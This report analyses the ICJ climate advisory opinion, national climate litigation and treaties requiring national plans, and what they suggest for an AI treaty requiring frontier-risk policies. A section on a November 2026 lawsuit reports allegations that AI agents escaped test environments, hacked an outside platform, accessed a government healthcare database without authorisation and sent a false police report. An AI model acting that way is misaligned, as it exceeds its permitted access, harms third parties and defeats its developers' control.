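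Her count shows that the negotiators had "shall" available and chose not to use it. The comparison with the other two uses of "will" is less convincing, because they forecast events that no single government controls, whereas each government writes its own next NDC. A borrower seems to make a promise by saying "my next payment will be larger" but not by saying "prices will rise." The Court's reading is therefore reasonable, but it gives little weight to the choice of verb.

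Rajamani doubts that content standards can be read into the filing duty because of how the Court moved from the 1992 convention to the Paris Agreement in paragraph 236. The convention's duty to adopt policies that limit emissions is substantive, so it makes sense to examine whether the policies can do that, but the Paris duty is only to submit a document. The Court's conclusion still holds, because Article 4.3 separately sets standards for content. But in a treaty with a filing duty and no equivalent of Article 4.3, the argument for content standards would rest entirely on the reasoning in paragraph 236.

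Her third objection is to the 1.5°C goal. The decisions that the Court cited also reaffirmed the full range in Article 2, and the Court did not examine whether the Parties had agreed to drop its upper end. Judge Dire Tladi offered a different basis for the goal in his declaration, arguing that the treaty takes a science-based approach and that, given what scientists now know, using "well below 2°C" as the main target would undermine the treaty's purpose. This is a better argument, though it relies more on science than on anything the Parties agreed.

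The judges attached twelve separate opinions and declarations to the unanimous text. In one of them, Judges Dalveer Bhandari and Sarah Cleveland went further than the Court, arguing that NDCs must address all fossil fuel production, licensing and subsidies in line with 1.5°C. They relied partly on the 2023 Dubai decision, which called on Parties to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels. Rajamani replies that later conferences have not repeated that language, although Brazil tried hard to build on it in 2025. She doubts that politically charged decisions from big conferences can give a consistent signal of what a treaty means.

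### The negotiators' toolbox

In September 2025, Bodansky and Susan Biniaz, a former State Department climate lawyer, asked in the title of a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk! whether the opinion throws a wrench into negotiators' "toolbox" of problem-solving techniques.

Governments that wanted a duty and governments that refused one could both accept the word "will" in the Paris text, and governments that disagreed about the goal could accept a temperature range. Conference decisions that "encourage" something are fairly easy to adopt because nobody expects them to create a duty. The Court used all three to build a legal standard. Negotiators may now find such compromises harder to reach, because each side must consider how a court might read them ten years later.

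Le Moli defends the opinion in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and the Paris Agreement*, arguing that the Court's interpretation better reflects the Agreement's spirit. *ICJ*, an article in ECO, a newsletter that campaigners publish at climate talks, maintains that the Court created no new rules and only restated those that states had already signed. That understates what the Court did. Burri (2025), in *The ICJ’s Opinion on Climate Change*, counts the detailed obligations the Court found under the Paris Agreement among the opinion's "spectacular rulings", and even Rajamani describes the opinion as reading a "shall" into a "will".

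*A tool for turbulent times?*, from the German research institute IDOS, treats the opinion as a welcome addition to diplomacy, not a substitute for it. This may reassure people who fear that litigation will replace negotiation, but it does not help a drafter who needs a phrase both sides can accept.

The Court's own reply to the claim that governments have complete discretion over their NDCs may be the strongest. Some large emitters had argued that the climate treaties displaced other rules of international law. In paragraph 170, the Court answered that the Parties knew about those rules and could have written that the treaties displaced them. By the same logic, governments that want complete discretion over their NDCs could have written that into Article 4. But such a sentence would probably have been unacceptable to the small island states, which is why negotiators use ambiguous wording.

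### What the opinion strengthened

Rajamani treats a provision's legal character as a matter of degree and uses four main measures of it to assess the opinion.

| Measure | Meaning | Effect of the opinion on the duties about NDCs |
|---|---|---|
| Normative content | How clearly a provision sets a standard for states' behaviour | Stronger. An NDC must be able to make an adequate contribution to the 1.5°C goal |
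| Language | Whether the verb commands or recommends | Stronger. "Will" in Article 4.3 is now prescriptive |
| Precision | How exact the requirements are | Stronger, but no Party can read off a number for its own target |
| Oversight and review | How rigorously institutions check what states do | Unchanged |

The Court made the limits on discretion only slightly more precise. A government now knows that its climate pledge (NDC) may be judged against the 1.5°C warming limit, its past emissions and its level of development, but not how much weight each factor has.

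The opinion did not lift the limits on the expert reviewers and the compliance committee, because those limits come from rules that the Parties adopted and only the Parties can change. Rajamani therefore expects the opinion to have a muted effect inside the climate talks. Courts outside the system can use it more freely, and several national courts have already cited it.

### How governments have responded

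COP30, held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, was the first climate conference after the opinion. According to Rajamani, its decisions did not mention the opinion. The main one reaffirms the full temperature range and only "encourages" Parties to align their NDCs with global net zero emissions by around the middle of the century. She thinks one could read this as a rejection of the Court's view of 1.5°C or, at best, as "studied indifference". Governments have a reason to keep the higher figure. Scientists expect warming to pass 1.5°C in about five years, and if that were the only goal, everyone could soon see that governments had missed it.

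By March 2026, Rajamani found that only the recent NDCs of small island states, such as the Bahamas, Tuvalu and Vanuatu, referred to the opinion. Tabak's *What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, similarly concluded in April that concrete policy advances had been limited.

But this round of NDCs is not a very fair test. Half of the 128 Parties that filed new NDCs by the end of 2025 had filed them by September, and governments had probably done most of the work on many of the others before July. The next round is due in 2030.

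Governments have been more willing to support the opinion when doing so commits them to little. According to a United Nations transcript, 141 countries voted in the General Assembly for a resolution on the opinion. Britain voted for it and opposed every proposed amendment, because the text was a package from a long negotiation. Britain also repeated that neither the resolution nor the opinion is binding.

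### Which parts could apply to AI

The Court's rejection of purely formal filing would be the easiest part of its opinion to apply to an AI treaty, because all treaties require good faith, not only climate treaties. It would strengthen the case against the state that filed one empty sentence under the model clause.

A state with a mediocre policy would be in much less danger. The Court could judge the quality of NDCs because the Paris Agreement contains Article 4.3 and a temperature goal. The model clause has neither, and AI has no parent treaty that a judge could take a substantive duty from.

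A goal would help only if it were specific. If the treaty's purpose were "to reduce severe risks from frontier AI", almost any policy would contribute to it. A more specific purpose would be to ensure that nobody can use a frontier model to get expert help with making a biological weapon. A state that hosted developers but did not require them to test their models for this ability would then struggle to show that its contribution was adequate.

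Even then, a court could not add up national efforts as it can tonnes of carbon dioxide. If nineteen states tested every model and the twentieth let a developer publish an untested one, people everywhere could download it. Because one lax state could undo much of the others' work, a standard of adequate contribution might be stricter for each state with developers than it is under the Paris Agreement.

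The customary duty to prevent harm is harder to transfer to AI. The Court traced it to a 1941 arbitration over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, and in 2025 it applied the duty to the climate system as well. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, treats it as a rule of environmental law. Most harms people fear from frontier AI, such as cyberattacks, are not environmental.

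But the Court also cited a broader principle from its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. A government that knew a company on its territory was running an AI system that attacked a neighbour's power grid, and did nothing, could well be in breach. It would be much harder to derive a duty to test models before anyone had misused them.

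Lawyers who wanted to argue for such a duty could use two other parts of the opinion. The Court held in paragraph 275 that the required care increases with both the probability and the seriousness of the harm, so an unlikely but catastrophic harm might be enough. It agreed in paragraph 294 that a state fails to be diligent if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". But the Court called the standard for climate stringent partly because the science is beyond dispute. Experts still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes from AI are, so a court might require some care without being able to say how much.

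Customary law also binds states that have not joined the climate treaties. Under paragraph 315, if such a state does not cooperate with the Parties in an equivalent way, it has the full burden of showing that its policies meet its customary duties. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, so it can avoid the filing duty but not, in the Court's view, the duty to prevent harm. A state that stayed out of an AI treaty would have a much better argument that it owed other states nothing specific. Demanding readings of an AI treaty could therefore more easily lead members to leave.

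### Whether governments would avoid soft clauses

There is only weak evidence that the opinion has already made governments warier. ECO reported that some Parties insisted the climate talks were a place for collaboration, not litigation, and the silence at Belém is consistent with that attitude. But many of these governments had resisted rules on the content of NDCs for years before the opinion.

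Negotiators of an AI treaty would start with the opinion in front of them, however, and their lawyers would probably look for every phrase that a court could harden. They might strike out "will" and use "may" or "recognize" instead. They might also object to an ambitious statement of purpose, or refuse to let an annual conference adopt encouraging declarations about what national policies should contain. The safest course would be a disclaimer such as:

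> Nothing in this treaty, and no decision of the Parties' conference, limits a Party's discretion over the content of its national frontier-risk policy.

American negotiators would have a particular reason to want this sentence. After paragraph 236, a duty to file a policy may no longer be purely procedural, which would weaken a president's case for joining without Senate approval.

The disclaimer would make it easier for governments to join, but it would also protect a state that filed one empty sentence as its policy. To prevent that, negotiators could list a few matters that every policy must cover and apply the disclaimer to everything else. Governments would then know before joining what a court could require of them, which is fairer than finding out later from a court's interpretation of the word "will". Agreeing on the list may be hard, since the Parties to the Paris Agreement have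 been trying to agree on something similar since 2015.

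## Courts that enforce self-set climate commitments

A country doesn't break the Paris Agreement merely by missing its NDC, but people there may still be able to sue. National judges can issue orders that a government normally has to obey, and the law they apply may be stricter than the treaty.

A climate pledge can become enforceable in court if parliament writes its numerical target into a statute. Without a statute, claimants can argue that a constitution or a human rights treaty obliges the state to protect them from climate change, and use the pledge as evidence of how well the state is doing so.

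### Duty of care and human rights

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands to make it cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. A district court ordered the cut in 2015, relying on a duty of care in Dutch civil law. Higher courts upheld the order on a different basis, Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect the right to life and the right to private and family life.

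The state answered that its only obligation was an EU-wide target of 20 per cent. It added that the higher figure came from a range meant for rich countries as a group, and that the Netherlands couldn't solve a global problem alone. In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court rejected all of these arguments. It held that the Convention obliges each state to do its part, however small its emissions. The court said that politicians should in principle decide how large that part is, and that courts may step in only in "clear-cut" cases where the state falls below its minimum fair share.

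The judges found the minimum in a 2007 IPCC scenario in which developed countries cut emissions by 25–40 per cent by 2020. Climate conferences had repeatedly endorsed that range. Their decisions were not binding, but the judges gave them weight because they expressed a very widely shared view.

The appeal court also held the state's unexplained change of target against it. Dutch policy had once aimed for a 30 per cent cut, and a minister's letter of 2009 showed that the government thought anything below the 25–40 per cent range would lack credibility. It later adopted the EU's 20 per cent target without giving a scientific reason.

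The order left the choice of measures to the government. According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, a case summary by an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, the government brought forward the closure of a coal plant from 2024 to 2019 and doubled its green energy subsidies for 2020 to €4 billion. The country met the target at the end of 2020, with help from the pandemic and cheap gas, but missed it in later years.

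The European Court of Human Rights considered the same question in a case brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women who argued that heatwaves endanger them. On 9 April 2024 it found that Switzerland had violated Article 8. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* lists the "critical gaps" the court found, including the lack of any quantified national limit on emissions. Switzerland had also missed its earlier targets. The judges accepted the association's claim but not those of four individual women, and they let Switzerland decide how to remedy the violation. On the same day they rejected two other climate cases, one by six young Portuguese against 33 states and one by a former French mayor, without ruling on any country's targets.

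Switzerland has complied only in part. It paid the costs award on time, but its government maintained that climate laws predating the judgment were already enough. In 2025 the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, which supervises how states carry out judgments, invited Switzerland to consider setting up an independent climate council. Switzerland refused on 30 September 2026. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) describes this as part of a pattern of resistance. On 4 December the Committee asked the government to explain how it will reach its 2030 target, which it is at risk of missing under current plans, according to Ticinonews' *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU* (2026). Blick's *Aînées pour le climat* (2026) reports that the Committee will return to the case by December 2027, more than three and a half years after the judgment.

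In January 2026 the Hague District Court applied KlimaSeniorinnen to Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands. Greenpeace had asked it to order net zero emissions by 2030, counting cuts that the Netherlands pays for abroad, and net zero on Dutch territory by 2040. The court refused to set any figure, but it found that the Dutch targets were insufficient and that the state had treated Bonaire's inhabitants worse than people in the European Netherlands without good reason. It gave the state eighteen months, until late July 2027, to put binding interim targets for the whole economy into legislation (*Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*).

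Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) explains that the judges mostly tested the state's justifications. The government could not show why it was fair for Dutch emissions per person to stay well above the global average budget, or why past emissions should be the starting point for future targets. It also had no targets between 2030 and 2050. For standards, the court drew on the World Court's opinion and on conference decisions. Verfassungsblog faults it for treating those decisions almost as if they were treaty provisions, which is a weakness on appeal. The state has appealed and asked to suspend the order on economy-wide targets in the meantime, according to BES Reporter's *State appeals court ruling in Bonaire climate case*.

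### Constitutional rights

Germany's 2019 climate law required a 55 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, compared with 1990, and set no targets for later years. In *Neubauer*, decided in March 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned from a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that a country can still emit. An official advisory council had put Germany's budget at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. Under the 2019 law, the country would use up nearly all of it by 2030. Later cuts would then have to be so drastic that they would restrict almost every freedom of people who were young in 2021. The judges let the 55 per cent target stand but ordered parliament to set post-2030 targets by the end of 2022.

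Within three months of the ruling, parliament went further than the court had ordered. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* records that parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent, added a target of 88 per cent for 2040, and brought the date for climate neutrality forward to 2045.

South Korea's Constitutional Court used similar reasoning in August 2024. It left the 2030 target in place because it considered that number a matter for the legislature, but it found that having no targets for 2031–2049 violated the right to a healthy environment. The National Assembly missed the deadline of 28 February 2026 and amended the law that September. International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)* lists the new required cuts as 53–61 per cent for 2035, 69–80 per cent for 2040 and 84–90 per cent for 2045. The 2035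 range matches the one in South Korea's NDC, so a figure that the government chose for an international filing now has the force of national law.

Claimants have also lost constitutional cases. After Neubauer, young people filed eleven complaints against ten German states. The Constitutional Court rejected them because federal law set no emission limits for individual states, according to ESCR-Net's *Neubauer et al v Germany*. In the United States, 21 young people asked a federal court in *Juliana* to order a national plan to phase out fossil fuels. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2020 because it thought judges had no power to order such a plan.

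### Climate statutes

British courts have enforced targets without relying on rights. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to set five-year limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, to prepare policies that will enable the country to meet them, and to report those policies to Parliament.

Environmental groups challenged the government's net zero strategy under this law, and in July 2022 the High Court found it unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for 2033–2037. But they had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute, so he could not properly judge whether the plan would work, and the report to Parliament left out the shortfall. The government had to write a new plan, which it published in March 2023.

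The same groups challenged that plan too. In May 2024 the court held that the minister had approved it on the assumption that every policy would succeed in full, without enough information about the risk that some would not. The government published a third plan in October 2025. The judges required only a plan that a properly informed minister could believe would work, and never ordered a cut in emissions. This requirement is fairly close to the effort duty in Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement, except that courts can enforce the requirement.

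In October 2021 the Paris Administrative Court went further and ordered the French state to make up for 15 million tonnes of emissions, what remained of its excess over its own first carbon budget. Two years later the court found that the state had done so, though late.

### A direct challenge to an NDC

Mexico's 2020 NDC repeated its 2015 pledge to cut 2030 emissions to 22 per cent below a projected level. But the government raised the projection from 973 to 991 million tonnes, so the same percentage allowed about 14 million tonnes more emissions. Greenpeace Mexico argued that this violated the constitutional right to a healthy environment and the principle that the protection of rights must not be weakened. In 2021 a court suspended the new NDC while the case continued, which put the older one back in force.

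The order was provisional, so it didn't establish that the 2020 NDC was unlawful. In November 2022 the government filed another NDC, promising a 35 per cent cut. By contrast, the judge in Brazil refused an interim order against an NDC that had been weakened far more in the same way.

### Whose number the courts used

Youn (2025), a lawyer for the Korean claimants, compares several of these cases by asking whether the court was willing to judge a specific target. The Dutch judges did so using IPCC scenarios, while the Korean court found no standard for doing so. A further question is whether the state would have been safer with a weaker pledge.

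| What the court did | Cases | Would a weaker pledge have protected the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Held the state to its own number | UK 2022 and 2024, France 2021 | Largely, since the state would have had less to deliver |
| Imposed a higher number | Urgenda 2019, Brussels 2023 | No |
| Ordered the state to set missing numbers | Neubauer 2021, South Korea 2024, Bonaire 2026 | Only partly, since a court can review the new numbers |
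| Restored an earlier number | Mexico 2021 | Only if the earlier pledge had also been weak |
| Refused to judge the number | Juliana 2020, South Korea's 2030 target | It needed no protection |

Courts have rarely imposed a higher target than the one a government set itself. Besides Urgenda, the main example is from 2023, when the Brussels Court of Appeal ordered Belgian authorities to cut emissions by at least 55 per cent by 2030. The environmental group Milieudefensie tried the same approach against a company, Shell. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, but an appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. The appeal court accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions but found no agreed percentage that applied to an individual company.

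### Do enforceable pledges become weaker pledges?

Governments that fear a lawsuit might promise less, as Stern warned the Senate before Paris. This objection is strongest against courts that hold a state to its own number. A court that imposes an outside minimum gives a government no reason to pledge less, although the Dutch appeal court's use of the abandoned 30 per cent target gives ministers a reason to avoid announcing ambitious targets.

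Germany, the Netherlands and Britain all set higher targets after losing in court, but so far this is only weak evidence against the objection. Germany raised its 2030 target from 55 to 65 per cent, and the Netherlands raised its own from 49 to 55 per cent. Britain lost its second case in May 2024 and in November announced an 81 per cent cut by 2035, up from 68 per cent by 2030. However, the Dutch increase followed a change in EU law, and Britain had elected a new government between the ruling and the announcement. Many countries that had not been sued were also raising their targets in the same years.

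There is better evidence that governments weaken the laws that enforce their targets. In November 2023 a Berlin court ordered the German government to adopt emergency programmes for transport and buildings, which had exceeded annual limits in the climate law. The next year, parliament kept the 65 per cent target but changed the law so that a single sector's failure no longer triggers such a programme. A coalition including Greenpeace and some of the original Neubauer claimants is suing over the change. In the Netherlands, the 55 per cent target is only an aspirational goal in the Climate Act, and politicians have proposed limiting the right of interest groups to sue the state.

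Switzerland's refusal to create a climate council also fits this pattern, since a court could have used the council's advice to make the comparison Mayer proposes. The Swiss government may have had other reasons, but a council would have given its critics more to cite.

Governments can also leave the treaty. When Canada announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol, its environment minister cited the billions of dollars it would otherwise have to spend on allowances to meet its target. Canada's Kyoto target was internationally binding, however, and none of the states that lost the cases above has left the Paris Agreement as a result.

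### Which of these grounds exist for AI

Human rights law would be the most obvious ground for citizens to challenge a weak national frontier-risk policy filed by a European government. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to take steps against hazardous industrial activities, including private ones, and the Dutch Supreme Court held that this duty covers risks that may only arise in the longer term. An association would probably have a better chance than an individual, who would struggle to show that a future AI disaster threatens her more than anyone else. But the European Court of Human Rights tied its generous rule on associations to the special features of climate change, so it might not extend the rule to AI.

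Proving the danger would be harder for AI than for climate change. In Urgenda the state accepted the climate science and the need to act urgently, and argued mainly about what the law required. A government would contest almost every claim about catastrophic AI risk. AI also has no equivalent of the 25–40 per cent range, which states had endorsed at successive conferences. A judge might therefore follow the Bonaire court and ask the government to justify its measures. A state whose entire policy is to address AI risks "as appropriate" would find that difficult.

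The reasoning in Neubauer would transfer less easily to AI because it depends on a fixed carbon budget, in which each tonne emitted today leaves less for later, and AI development uses up nothing comparable. The nearest parallel is a dangerous model released for anyone to download. Nobody can recall it, so a government that permits the release also limits what later governments can do. No constitutional court seems to have considered this argument.

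A statute would give courts the strongest basis for enforcing a commitment, but AI laws mostly put duties on developers, and none of the leading ones sets the government a target like a carbon budget. The hypothetical state that tested seven of ten models had probably met its effort duty under the treaty, but it would have broken domestic law if parliament had turned the national policy into a law requiring the government to test every model above the threshold. Under a law on the British pattern, a judge could ask whether officials had told the minister that they had enough staff to test only seven.

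American claimants would have fewer options. The Senate has not approved the European Convention's nearest equivalents as law that people can enforce in US courts, and US judges generally apply a treaty provision directly only if it was meant to work without legislation. If a president joined an AI treaty without congressional approval, on the basis that it needed no new law, citizens would therefore have little to sue on. Juliana suggests that federal judges would also be reluctant to order a national plan.

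### The November 2026 suit against AI developers

American campaigners have instead sued the companies under state law. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). No court has ruled on the case.

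Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the lead plaintiff and its partners, relies on a broad California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a report by a small news site, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

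- making AI systems that improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or comfort of the community.

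Standing is the first obstacle. Since 2004 a private plaintiff under this statute has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to the practice, so the nonprofits could plausibly meet it. Attorneys general don't need to show such a loss.

The plaintiffs can point to harm that has already happened. They allege that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked an outside platform, and that AI models gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But these incidents support a narrower order than the ban on new models that the plaintiffs want. A court could instead require better containment of agents.

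The five practices also differ in how clearly the law already forbids them. Hacking is illegal, but computer crime laws usually require intent, and a company will say it never meant its agents to break in. No statute forbids developing artificial general intelligence, so that part of the case depends on persuading a judge that it is unfair or a nuisance. As in the Shell appeal, a court might accept a general duty of care but find no agreed standard from which to derive a specific limit.

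The suit does not involve a self-set commitment, and state laws on developers' own safety frameworks leave enforcement to public officials. But the plaintiffs use the companies' own statements much as the Dutch appeal court used the government's abandoned target. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI will go very badly at about 25 per cent. If such statements hurt companies in court, their lawyers will probably advise executives to make fewer of them, and the public would learn less about the risks.

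Public officials have had more effect so far. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and in September he asked a judge to stop it from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The judge has not yet ruled. After the filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards (Tuoi Tre News, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development*), though the lawsuit may not have been the only reason for the pause. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

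AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", alleging that this illegally restrains competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Developers can therefore face one lawsuit for building new models and another for voluntarily agreeing with each other to slow down. They would have a much better defence against the second lawsuit if a statute required the slowdown.

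## Required national plans in biodiversity, chemicals and nonproliferation

Governments required national plans from one another long before the Paris Agreement, and three other treaties still require them. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 covers every UN member except the United States. In December 2022 its Parties adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which sets 23 targets for 2030, including conserving 30 per cent of the world's land and sea. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 bans or restricts chemicals such as PCBs, which persist in the environment for years and build up in animals and people. The Minamata Convention of 2013 limits the use of mercury, which small-scale miners mix with ore to extract gold.

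UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It requires every state to have certain laws but does not require a national plan.

| | Biodiversity | Stockholm | Minamata | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write a plan | Every Party | Every Party, within two years of becoming bound | Only a Party that finds its small-scale gold mining "more than insignificant", within three years | Nobody, though the Council encourages voluntary plans |
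| Duty to carry it out | None in the article on plans | "Endeavour to implement" | "Implement" | None, but the laws are compulsory |
| Required content | Measures relevant to the Party, with targets it sets itself | How the Party will meet the treaty's rules on chemicals | Eleven items listed in Annex C | None |
| Review | Parties' conference, on collective progress only | Parties' conference and, under procedures agreed in 2023, a compliance committee | The Party's own review every three years, and a facilitative committee | A committee of the Council, with a group of experts |
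| Support | Grants from the Global Environment Facility, a fund financed mainly by richer countries | The same fund | The same fund | The committee passes requests for help to states that offer it |

### Writing a plan and carrying it out

*Article 6. General Measures for Conservation and Sustainable Use* of the Convention on Biological Diversity requires each Party to develop national strategies, plans or programmes in accordance with its "particular conditions and capabilities". The article sets no deadline and doesn't oblige a Party to submit, update or carry out its plan. Other articles require Parties to protect species and habitats, but mostly only "as far as possible and as appropriate".

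The Parties' conference sets the deadlines through its decisions. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Mechanisms for planning, monitoring, reporting and review* (2022), the conference requested that Parties align their plans with the new targets and submit them by its next meeting, which opened in October 2024. It asked governments that could not finish in time to send a list of national targets instead. Because this was only a request, a government that missed the deadline but still had an older plan probably broke no treaty duty. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, renewing the NDC is a binding duty.

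The two chemicals treaties also cover implementation of the plans. A Stockholm Party must "endeavour to implement" its plan, and a Minamata Party must "develop and implement" one. The first is an obligation of conduct, and so is the second on Bodansky's reading of "implement". A Party that files a plan and ignores it therefore breaches either treaty, but would not breach the model clause for AI.

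### What the plans must contain

A Stockholm plan is mostly a schedule for meeting goals that the treaty has already set. For example, Parties are meant to take PCBs out of electrical equipment by 2025. A country can't do that until it knows where its old transformers are, so plans typically include an inventory. The Parties have added chemicals to the treaty since 2009, and a Party should update its plan whenever it becomes bound by an addition. Most Parties have submitted a first plan, many of them late, and far fewer have kept up with the updates.

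Biodiversity plans leave much more to each government. The 2022 decision lists national targets, actions to meet them, and monitoring arrangements as common elements, but provides that each Party's revision should be "self-determined".

Minamata comes between the two. A Party that has small-scale gold mining using mercury must take steps to reduce the mercury and, where feasible, eliminate it. If the Party determines that this mining is more than insignificant, it must notify the secretariat and write a plan that covers everything in Annex C. That includes:

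- national objectives and reduction targets
- an estimate of how much mercury miners use and how they use it
- steps to bring informal miners under regulation
- strategies to stop traders from diverting mercury to the mines
- a public health strategy
- a schedule for carrying out the plan

The plan must also contain actions to eliminate four practices that release a great deal of mercury or expose people to it: mixing mercury into all of the ore instead of a concentrate, burning the resulting amalgam of mercury and gold in the open, burning it in residential areas, and using cyanide on material that contains mercury without first removing the mercury. Annex C doesn't itself ban these practices. The government chooses the actions and sets its own reduction targets, but the plan must include both.

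### Resolution 1540 inverts the hybrid design

The Council acted in 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all member states without their ratification. It decided that every state "shall" adopt and enforce "appropriate effective" laws against non-state actors who try to make, acquire or use these weapons. States must also secure and account for related materials, and control their export. The Council only "calls upon" states to submit a first report within six months. Later resolutions encouraged states to write voluntary action plans.

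Under Resolution 1540, a state that has filed a careful action plan is still in breach if its criminal law would let a private group make nerve gas. A state with good laws and border controls is not in breach, even if it has never written a plan. The model clause for AI would reverse both results.

Each state still drafts its own laws, and the meaning of "appropriate effective" is open to dispute. The committee records which measures each state has taken but cannot punish gaps. By 2016 more than 170 states had sent it a first report, many of them years after the six-month deadline. Far fewer have volunteered an action plan. This is unsurprising, since the laws are compulsory and a plan brings a government little except easier access to help.

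Several governments objected in 2004 that the fifteen members of the Security Council were legislating for all other countries. The same objection would apply to a resolution on AI, and either the United States or China could veto one. Both might accept a rule against terrorists obtaining stolen AI models, but they probably would not accept one that restricted their own developers.

### How the biodiversity plans came in

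In *COP17*, Dunne (2026) counted the new biodiversity plans shortly before the October 2026 conference in Yerevan, Armenia. Only 15 per cent of Parties had met the 2024 deadline, and 113 of 196 had filed two years later. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Update on national biodiversity strategies and action plans* (2025) gives the secretariat's figures for October 2025.

| | Around the October 2024 deadline | October 2025 | October 2026 |
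|---|---|---|---|
| Parties with a new or revised plan | 15% | 58 (30%) | 113 (58%) |
| Parties with national targets | 119 (61%) | 142 (72%) | 175 (89%) |

Governments found it much easier to submit national targets than national plans, which have to explain how the government will reach its targets.

The number of plans is low partly because the count excludes plans adopted before the 2022 conference. In October 2025, another 51 Parties had such plans that were still valid, 31 of them until 2030. The previous round, which followed the adoption of the Aichi targets in 2010, was slow too. The conference of the Convention on Biological Diversity counted 142 Parties that had submitted plans by December 2016. Eventually 175 Parties revised their plans, according to SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment organisation. The present round reached 113 in less than four years, so it may not be slower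 than the last one.

The reasons governments gave the secretariat for the delays included long consultations, slow approval procedures, too few staff and the burden of reporting to many treaties at once. Support also seems to matter. Some countries in Asia and the Pacific, eastern Europe and Latin America had trouble with the early stages of a Global Environment Facility project meant to help them. By May 2025, 63 per cent of Asia-Pacific Parties had submitted at least one national target, compared with 85 per cent in Africa. The secretariat suggests that the project's problems explain part of the regional differences.

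The number of plans almost doubled in the year before the Yerevan meeting, where the Parties were due to hold their first collective review. Almost half of the increase came from 28 African countries. The review may have served as a deadline, but some of these countries may have finished consultations that began years earlier.

### What was in them

Few of the early plans had much political or financial backing. The secretariat found that cabinets, heads of state or parliaments had approved about a third of the 51 plans Parties had submitted by May 2025, and that governments had adopted about half as policy instruments. Only about a quarter included cost estimates. In their national targets, governments reported still needing money, staff or other resources five times as often as having them.

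By July 2026, 162 Parties had set national targets, covering an average of 22 of the 23 global targets each. In the Aichi round, only about half of the Parties had set targets aligned with the global ones by 2020. The newer national targets were still narrow despite this coverage, because each global target has several parts and governments tended to choose the easier ones. Many countries set targets to promote incentives that help nature, but far fewer promised to cut subsidies that harm it, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026).

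Pledges on protected areas also add up to much less than the global goal of 30 per cent. Each government sets its own target, and the secretariat can report only the combined shortfall.

### Whether the plans changed policy

The best available evidence is the secretariat's global report for the Yerevan review. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026) describes the report's method. The secretariat used national reports from 129 Parties, plans from 89 and 3,693 national targets. For each global target, it measured how much the national targets covered, what share of those national targets governments rated as achieved or on track, and whether the available indicators were improving.

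Governments rated fewer than half of their national targets as on track. The share on track ranged from 50 per cent for protected areas to 26 per cent for harmful subsidies. These ratings probably overstate progress toward the global targets, because each government assesses itself against a target that it wrote. For example, a country that protects 12 per cent of its land could set a target of 15 per cent by 2030. If it reaches 14 per cent in 2026, it can truthfully report that it is on track, although its target is only half of what the global target implies.

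Varshney (2026) reports in *CBD COP17*, an article in the Indian magazine *Down To Earth*, that the world is on course to meet only one of the 23 targets, the one on limiting the effects of climate change on nature. Even that may be too optimistic, because in the July summary governments rated only 43 per cent of their own targets in this area as on track.

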